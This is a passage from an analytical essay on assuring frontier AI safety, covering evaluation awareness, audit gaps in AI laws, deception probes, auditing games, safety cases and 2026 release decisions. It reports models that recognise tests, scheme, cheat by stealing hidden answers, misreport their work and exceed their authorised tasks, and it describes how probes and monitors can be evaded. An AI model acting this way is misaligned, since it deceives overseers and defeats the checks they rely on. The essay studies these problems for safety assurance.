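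Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used an interpretability method called natural language autoencoders and found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 commented on being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that silent recognition is much more common than open recognition. That is plausible, but the figures come from different tests, so the difference between them does not measure how much more common it is.

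Many tests are easy for a model to spot. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro some prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and asked what job the prompts' author probably had. The model very often guessed a safety researcher or an AI engineer, but rarely did so for prompts from real applications.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for assurance only if it changes what the model does. The most direct evidence that it can comes from work on training models not to scheme, which OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it, the training made covert misbehaviour rarer in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased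 when they inserted such reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

Other results on the effect of test awareness are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises one study in which the effect varied in size and direction between models. In another study, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. An assessor therefore can't assume either that test awareness has distorted a particular result or that it hasn't.

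Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, has helped evaluators notice when it recognises a test or plans to deceive, but this method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI stated when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The company found this largely in adversarial tests, where it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought.

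### Claims that behavioural evidence can support

Seth and Sankarapu call assurance *fragile* if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind for the claim. A claim backed by fragile assurance may still be true. If a company announces after 300 clean runs that its agent has no hidden aims, the company might be right, but the runs don't show that it is.

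They accept behavioural evidence for many other claims. They consider it sufficient for limits on bias and robustness and for showing that a capability is present, and insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. For the coding agent, the division looks roughly like this:

| Claim | What behavioural tests can support |
|---|---|
| The agent can switch off its monitoring | One success is enough |
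| Typing mistakes in the instructions raise its error rate by at most two points | Usually enough, since the claim is about outputs and the agent has no obvious reason to hide anything |
| It can't switch off its monitoring | Some support, if testers have brought out its full ability and it isn't underperforming on purpose |
| It switches off monitoring in fewer than 1% of real tasks | Some support, if it behaves in real work as it does in tests |
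| It has no hidden aim of escaping monitoring | Not enough without other evidence |

Seth and Sankarapu are unclear about when behavioural tests can show that a model *can't* do something. They list "narrow capability bounds" among the things these tests can show and "bounded catastrophic capability" among those they can't, but don't explain where one ends and the other begins.

For claims about how often something happens, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the distortion itself. They define the evaluation differential as

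*ED = rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use*

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the safety claim is that it schemes in at most 10% of real ones. If being tested reduces scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the real rate is 25%. The claim is then false, even though the test rate is well below the 10% limit and seems to confirm it.

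An average score can't show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in realistic settings. A model that misbehaves in none of the test-like runs and all of the realistic ones can have the same average as one that misbehaves in half of each. The TRACE audit procedure therefore repeats the original tasks in realistic settings and removes possible signs of a test one at a time to see which ones change the behaviour. It then limits the safety claim to what the comparison supports, for example by narrowing a claim about real use to one about behaviour under test conditions.

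An outsider can do most of this with ordinary access to the model, which is an advantage. But the realistic setting has to be convincing, and Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that some tasks exist only as tests, so there is no real setting to compare them with. Attempts to escape human control may often fall into this group. They also warn that the audit could become merely for show if the developer alone decides what counts as realistic. So far they have applied TRACE only to published reports, without running new tests.

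### The audit gap in 21 instruments

Even where better evidence exists, outsiders may not be able to obtain it. Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the distance between the access that an instrument's accepted evidence presumes and the access that independent assessors can achieve. They place both on a five-level scale:

- behavioural: assessors send inputs and see outputs
- outside-the-box: they also read documentation
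- grey-box: they see activations or other internal data, usually under contract or in a secure environment
- white-box: they have the full weights, the training data and the training process
- state-embedded: a government body uses legal powers to get privileged access

Achievable access here means the highest level that the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and the safety research organisation FAR.AI routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument is rated green if this level is enough, amber if special arrangements could provide the additional access needed, and red if assessors would need access that they don't have at scale.

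Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions. They included the other four for comparison, among them the companies' own safety frameworks and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Sixteen instruments are rated amber. Three are red: the AI Act's Articles 14, 16 and 43 on high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047. Singapore's AI Verify has the best rating, a mix of green and amber, because most of what it tests is visible in outputs. A United Nations resolution has no rating.

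They expect the gap to last because behavioural tests are simple and convenient, and suit companies that want to release quickly and governments that want their national industries to compete. They don't claim to have measured a trend.

The coding is weaker than the argument it is meant to support. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text: Article 55, SB 53, AI Verify and China's interim measures on generative AI. For the rest, including the red row on Articles 14, 16 and 43, they relied on secondary sources and official summaries.

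SB 53's rating also doesn't fit the paper's own definition of a gap. The paper lists the same presumed access for SB 53, Article 55 and South Korea's law, namely access to behaviour and documentation, but rates SB 53 red and the other two amber. Outside evaluators already test behaviour and some read documents, so by the definition SB 53 should have a small gap at most. The reason given is that nobody can verify the law's claims about catastrophic risk with that access. This may be right, but then the colour reflects how hard the claims are to verify and no longer compares two levels of access. Smaller errors include a count of four red rows in the text where the table has three, and a description of the United Arab Emirates' AI strategy, which dates from 2017, as later than 2019.

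Seth and Sankarapu tested whether their result depends on disputed ratings. They found that moving five amber rows towards green would not change the overall finding, because the most serious claims would still be unverifiable. Their assumption that these instruments contain such claims guaranteed this result.

### Whether the laws ask for proof of absence

Most of the 21 instruments don't seem to require proof of a model's aims. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks, and under the Code of Practice even a misaligned model can pass if the remaining risk is acceptable. Several of the instruments are voluntary, so they can't require proof of anything.

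The worked example for SB 53 in Seth and Sankarapu's appendix shows how they add the absence claims to what the law requires. They list the law's explicit requirements as a transparency report on catastrophic risk and a 15-day limit for reporting critical incidents. They then ask what developers would have to know about their models for the report to be meaningful, and here they add the absence of "loss-of-control precursors". They mention hidden objectives only later, when they choose the colour. This is a reasonable view of what a good report would need, but it is their inference and is not in the statute.

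They also point out that the AI Act requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. The criticism is fair, but understanding why a credit system rejected an applicant is a different task from finding out whether a model has concealed aims.

In another appendix, Seth and Sankarapu concede much of this. Many of the instruments deliberately ask for an accountable process, such as documented risk management and incident reporting, because regulators know that absolute verification is impossible. On this reading, the audit gap is "partly by design". They maintain that for the most serious risks, the wording of the laws still overstates what such a process can deliver.

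The title of the paper overstates what the laws demand, though the paper's argument about evidence still holds in a weaker form. A provider that has to estimate the probability of loss of control must also estimate, at least implicitly, the chance that its model conceals an aim, and tests that find no sign of concealment may hardly change that estimate. Companies also voluntarily claim that a model lacks some property, as Google DeepMind did when it argued that its model was unable to scheme.

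A provider can avoid the absence claim by arguing that its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable even if the model were misaligned, an approach researchers call AI control. For the coding agent, the provider would have to show that reviewers and monitoring software catch harmful changes whatever the agent's aims are. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits the risk only while the safeguards hold, and that statutes often concern the model itself. This reply depends on their reading of the statutes, because if the duty is to keep risk acceptable, evidence about control addresses it directly.

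### The proposed evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want lawmakers to state what behavioural tests can establish and to set different standards for claims that a model lacks a given property. They also propose that the voluntary testing outside evaluators already do before a release include internal evidence from the model's weights, activations or training history.

In their pilot protocol, the provider makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", for example that it refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, the provider supplies three kinds of internal evidence:

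- **Linear probe.** A simple classifier reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour.
- **Activation patching.** Researchers replace the activations in one part of the model with those from a different input. If the model then stops refusing, that part helps to cause the refusals.
- **Before-and-after comparison.** Researchers compare the model before and after safety training to check that the training produced the mechanism.

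An independent body or the verifier sets minimum results before anyone runs the analysis. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one at least 95% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.5. Patching has to shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference has to be positive. The provider and the verifier may agree on stricter limits but not looser ones.

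The verifier then repeats the analysis in a secure enclave, protected hardware that can run the model without revealing its weights. The computing budget is also fixed beforehand, at perhaps one day on a single H100 chip, so that neither side can keep searching for the result it wants. The verifier publishes a report whether or not the results hold up. Setting thresholds in advance and requiring publication would also improve behavioural tests.

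But the pilot's example is a poor match for the problem of hidden aims, because a model's refusal to help with weapons is visible in its outputs. "The model has no hidden aim" might not qualify as a claim under the protocol, which excludes anything that the verifier can't decide on a separate set of test examples. Seth and Sankarapu also take the 0.95 limit from research on detecting deception, while the pilot's probe detects prompts that the model should refuse.

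They believe that probes and smaller patching experiments can run in enclaves today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They describe full patching as aspirational on frontier models with 405 billion parameters or more, although the laws are mainly concerned with frontier models. They also describe as aspirational any comparison that needs the model as it was before safety training, which companies may not want to share.

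### How well probes detect deception

The 0.95 limit draws on a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Seth and Sankarapu report that its probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of them at that false-alarm rate would flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, which would still leave assessors with a lot of work.

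A high AUROC can also go with a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on transcripts of Gemini agents, some of which had falsified information. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, which would pass the pilot's threshold. When set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts, so a probe on the agent's own activations might do better. A pilot should still set a minimum detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, as well as an AUROC threshold.

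Probes may also fail on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes. On the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 1.00 on new examples of the same kind, but 0.147 on examples where the model contradicted its own apparent beliefs. A score that low means the probe usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive.

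The largest model's probes fell to chance level when the model wrote in unusual styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's. Training on several styles solved this problem, and the probes then averaged about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. More varied training data may therefore fix some failures, but this experiment varied the writing style, not the kind of deception.

Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples from the factual dataset, the model gave the right answer despite an instruction to lie. The probe scored these examples as highly as the successful lies. It may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the instruction to lie.

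Deception detectors are hard to evaluate because nobody has a good collection of real deception to test them against. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that this is the main obstacle to progress on detectors. A useful test needs examples in which a model is trying to create a false belief for some purpose, and most existing examples could be role-play. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist would. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a similarly ambiguous scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot that can hide insider trading from its manager. Bilal Chughtai co-authored both that work and the later criticism by Smith and colleagues.

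### What auditing games show

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask teams that don't know the objective to find it. Seth and Sankarapu rely on a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They report that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Because there were only four teams and the comparison team also lacked the data, the result can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

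Seth and Sankarapu cite *AuditBench*, a larger test, as a sign that internal auditing is becoming practical. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of investigations.

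The best tool, which didn't look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It removed the chat format and had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text written by another model. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the type that was easiest to audit. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. One tool that altered activations to make models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because models then falsely confessed to misbehaviour.

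This weakens the case for putting internal evidence at the centre of assurance now. It doesn't refute the pilot, because Sheshadri and colleagues tested open-ended searches by an AI investigator, while the pilot checks a specific claim with different methods. Implanted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools in a similar way, notes it is unclear whether success on implanted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

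Some evidence also supports examining a model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Qingyu Yin and colleagues, who used probes on reasoning models and found that the internal signal for refusal dropped sharply just before the final answer. Someone who read only the answer would not have known that the model had been close to refusing.

### Whether developers could game internal evidence

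A company could probably produce a model that deceives without a probe detecting it. Kumar describes an experiment by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner in which training a model against a probe reduced the probe's scores to chance while the model went on deceiving. The experiment didn't test whether a new probe could have detected the deception. A company might also produce such a model by accident, for example if it used a probe to choose between versions of a model and later offered the same probe as evidence.

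Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. They accept that a developer could train a model to have a neat internal signal that has little to do with its behaviour in use. They would therefore require all three kinds of evidence (a probe result, a causal effect and a change during training), because faking them together is harder than faking one. This helps less than it might, because the verifier follows the provider's published code. Repeating the analysis would expose invented results, but if the analysis measures the wrong thing, the verifier would get the same wrong answer.

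Vishwarupe and colleagues prefer to put behaviour first, partly because an audit that depends on internal evidence also depends on the developer's cooperation. They add that a signal inside a model shows what the model represents, but an assessor still has to show that the signal affects what the model does. The two proposals could work together. For example, if a probe found signs of test recognition in a quarter of the coding agent's clean runs, the assessor would know which runs to repeat in a more realistic setting.

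Seth and Sankarapu both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company, and specialists in interpretability would benefit if regulators adopted their proposal. But they ask for a voluntary pilot and don't want regulators to require internal evidence yet. They also say they would change their minds within two or three years if, for example, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if internal evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from misaligned ones. If nobody can make internal evidence reproducible enough, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to substantiate.

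## Turning test results into a decision on compliance

Under the EU Code of Practice, the provider decides whether the test results are good enough and also writes the rule for deciding. It has to show the AI Office both the rule and its reasoning, but it doesn't need the Office's approval before putting the model on the market.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the provider to define tiers, or levels of increasing danger, for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues want the tiers to be measurable, and at least one has to lie beyond anything the model has reached. The provider must define the tiers by the model's capabilities and may also use the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. If tiers don't suit a risk, the provider can use another criterion, except for the four specified risks. Loss of control is one of the four, so every provider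 needs tiers for it.

A provider could therefore follow the rule with tiers that measure only the model's capabilities and ignore how it tends to behave. METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a reason to focus on capabilities (METR, 2026). METR thinks current models' limited capabilities reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control more than their alignment does, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

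The coding agent from the earlier sections might have these tiers, with invented numbers:

| Tier | Definition | What the company must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled engineer 8 hours | Logs of everything the agent does |
| 2 | Completes half of the tasks that take 40 hours | Software that checks every action, and human approval for changes to the monitoring |
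| 3 | Completes half of the tasks that take 160 hours, or gets past the monitoring in more than 1% of trials when told to try | No use inside or outside the company until stronger safeguards have passed their tests |

The provider also has to justify the tiers, which is harder than writing them. A task that takes a week isn't dangerous in itself, so the provider would have to argue that an agent below the 40-hour line couldn't plan and hide serious sabotage. It would then have to explain why the line is at 40 hours and not 20.

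The provider must also add a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment (such as under-elicitation), and safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. Suppose the agent completes half of the tasks that take 15 hours. The company thinks better tools could have raised the 15 hours by half, and it expects updates to double the figure before the next assessment. The adjusted figure is 15 × 1.5 × 2 = 45 hours, so the agent needs the safeguards for tier 2 now. A more optimistic company with the same test result might add only 25% and plan for no updates. Its adjusted figure would be about 19 hours, and its agent would stay in tier 1.

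Under Measure 4.2, a provider may develop a model, use it internally or sell it only if it has found the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This duty is strict, but a provider with a lenient criterion for acceptable risk will seldom have to stop.

The AI Office can check the criterion, because the provider's report must include a detailed justification and the size of the margins. But the provider can submit the report on the day the model goes on the market. A provider that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

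Companies wrote rules like these before the law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for the EU and California that the company updates itself, covers both laws' definitions of serious risk.

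### One model, three scores

A measurable tier doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used its "50% time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this from the model's results on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

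Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts, and the choice would put Sol in a different tier of the invented scale each time:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Invented tier |
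|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2 |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – | 3 |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers discard the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first is below the 50% line. When METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. Sol's two higher time-horizon estimates are far longer than the tasks, and METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

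METR's usual method makes sense for tracking progress, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. In a safety decision, however, a low score helps the developer, so the same method becomes lenient. Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, and the ability to steal hidden answers is also relevant to loss of control. A cautious assessor would fix the loopholes and repeat the tasks, or use the highest plausible score. Even with the usual method, the confidence interval reaches 40 hours, where the invented second tier begins.

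METR still judged that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but a provider whose tiers are defined only in hours would have no rule for such a case. The acceptance criterion should specify in advance how to score cheating and what to do if the measurement fails.

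### From evidence to argument

A safety case connects the test results to the decision on compliance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. The justification that the Code requires in the provider's report is much like a safety case.

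A safety case starts with a claim. For the coding agent, it might be that over the next six months, with its present tools and monitoring, the agent is unlikely to cause serious harm through misaligned behaviour. The company breaks this down into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and asks someone to challenge them:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent probably has no aim that would lead to sabotage | 300 clean test runs, probes of its activations, a review of its training | It may have recognised the tests |
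| If it had one, the safeguards would probably stop it | Trials in which testers told the agent to get past the monitoring | The testers may not have brought out its full ability |
| If it got past them, the harm would probably be limited | Narrow permissions, backups, a slow release process | Engineers may have widened the permissions since |

The company has to explain in its argument how these claims combine. Suppose it puts the chance of a harmful aim at 5%, the chance that an agent with such an aim gets past the safeguards at 10%, and the chance of serious harm after that at 20%. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%. But the second figure has to be for an agent that has already fooled the alignment tests, and such an agent is probably good at fooling monitors too. If it gets past the safeguards 60% of the time, the total is 0.6%, so the company's estimate would be six times too low even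 if it had tested each layer properly.

In 2025, Anthropic published an early attempt at something like a safety case, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models. A forum post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called it the first by a developer, although Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme could also be considered the first.

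Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if it is pervasive and unknown. The weaker wording makes sense for the same reason as the higher figure in the coding agent example.

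Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed pervasive misalignment with four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of the actual training, and the results of its alignment assessment. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are meant to support "very unlikely". This can work, because four independent arguments that each halved the odds of such misalignment would together cut them to a sixteenth. But if several arguments depend on the same kind of test, a flaw in that test weakens all of them. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that Anthropic's models recognise tests more often than it believes.

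The report includes a review by Claude, which few outsiders will accept as an independent challenge. METR provided an external review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore assess whether the argument is coherent, but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

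On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It wants companies to make a safety case before training begins. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

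The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set limits that block further progress. It quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover what happens after training, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, states that a model also needs a safety review before employees can use it and another before public release.

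In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi thought the training guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully followed them, but didn't know whether they would be enough. A veto by the head of safety is a real check on a research team in a hurry, but all the managers with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model.

### Two decisions in September 2026

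Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to the August Risk Report for the reasons. The company had recently raised the rating from "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains that disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

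The Risk Report covers models up to 15 July, so Anthropic needed further evidence to extend the rating to Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had the best score so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which uses thousands of simulated scenarios. It was also much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits it was given, and outside evaluators including METR tested it before release.

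A better score is usually good news, but METR's comments on Sol suggest some caution. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse problems. But it said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such problems, since they might have learned to hide them. Anthropic therefore also needs evidence that its audit would catch a model that hid its misbehavior, although METR's comments don't show that Opus 5.5 does this.

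OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The original Wall Street Journal report didn't name these evaluations. Without their names and scores, outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's release standard was.

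In these decisions, Anthropic estimated the risk of a catastrophe, while OpenAI looked at whether the model behaved well enough for its users. The decisions therefore don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was more dangerous than Opus 5.5, or that OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic. A model that often misreports its work could fail OpenAI's tests and still be too weak or too closely monitored to cause a catastrophe. A model with a hidden aim could also behave perfectly in ordinary work.

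Anthropic's question is closer to the one in Article 55. Anthropic released models under both ratings, so "low" was evidently acceptable, but readers can't tell from the rating how much more risk would be. A comparison with the previous model is easier to apply and to check, though the previous model may be a poor standard. A successor to GPT-6 Astra would pass this test even if it launched unrequested supply-chain attacks as often as Astra did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation.

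OpenAI deserves credit for holding the model back, but doing so may also have served its commercial interest. By Zvi's account, chief executive Sam Altman treated this as a normal business decision, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Withholding a model that customers badly wanted would be stronger evidence of restraint. OpenAI also hopes to train further models from the same base. The Code allows this, but Measure 4.2 covers development, so the risk has to be acceptable during that training too.

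### When a finding expires

Anthropic changed "very low" to "low" because of new information about its models' behaviour. To allow for such changes, the Code requires the provider to state in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the coding agent, the company might write that the finding lapses if the agent gets permission to start training runs, or if the monitoring catches less than 95% of the sabotage that testers plant. "If the risk increases" would be useless as a condition because nobody could tell when it had been met.

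| Event | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| A trigger point that it chose in advance, such as an amount of training compute or a wider group of users | Run lighter tests, which need not meet the quality rules in Appendix 3 |
| Worrying results from these tests, from monitoring or from incidents | Extend the assessment or repeat it in full |
| New training, tools or uses that materially undermine the justification | Update the report, and finish before releasing any deliberate change to the model |
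| A serious incident or near miss that undermines it, with this model or a similar one | Update the report |
| Better test methods, or signs that the old tests don't reflect real use | Update the report if this undermines the justification |
| Six months since the last report, for the provider's most capable models | Update the report, with some exceptions |

Monitoring after release can include user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and checks on reasoning that outsiders can't see. Under the rule on similar models, an incident at one company could also affect other companies. For instance, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, providers of comparable agents had reason to ask whether their own findings still held.

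The weak point is that the provider decides whether it has "reasonable grounds" to think its justification has failed, and then has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. One exception to the six-month rule applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. A provider can easily claim this if nobody has tested the propensities since. The ordinary duty to update still applies, though, if people start using the model differently.

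Some assessors already limit their findings in this way. METR had found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain risks. When OpenAI developed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether that finding still applied and found no critical changes to the model's architecture, affordances or training incentives. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend. Anthropic also claimed that its 2025 pilot covered future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Reusing findings saves work, but it's safe only if someone checks that each new model falls within their scope.

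OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks, available to employees on a limited basis, failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In both cases OpenAI stopped before it had a complete explanation, which is the right choice if continuing could cause serious harm.

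### Whether the state should set the limits

A developer that sets its own limits can also change them. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, had already criticised a change to the weapons threshold. A model used to meet it if it could significantly help attackers, but now must be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts. Zvi argues that this is strictly harder to reach and so weakens the policy, although Anthropic called the change a clarification in its system card. Anthropic may have a good reason for the change, since a vague threshold is hard to test. But a company whose models are approaching a limit is badly placed to judge whether the limit was too low. The Code requires a record of how and why a provider's framework changed, but it doesn't require anyone else to agree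 to the change.

Competition is another argument for common limits, because a careful company loses time and customers if its rivals accept more risk. OpenAI now makes this argument itself. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's case for international standards, with shared definitions of good evidence and agreed minimum levels of rigour for safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. This body could make limits easier to compare, but the companies would still be writing the limits they have to meet.

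The arguments for letting developers set limits are mostly practical. Developers know their models best, and a limit in a statute could become outdated as quickly as a fixed list of tests. METR could give a usable time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company, so a legal limit set in hours would have stopped working.

A proposal from OpenAI shows how hard it is to find a better measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to cross a limit, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub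 Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

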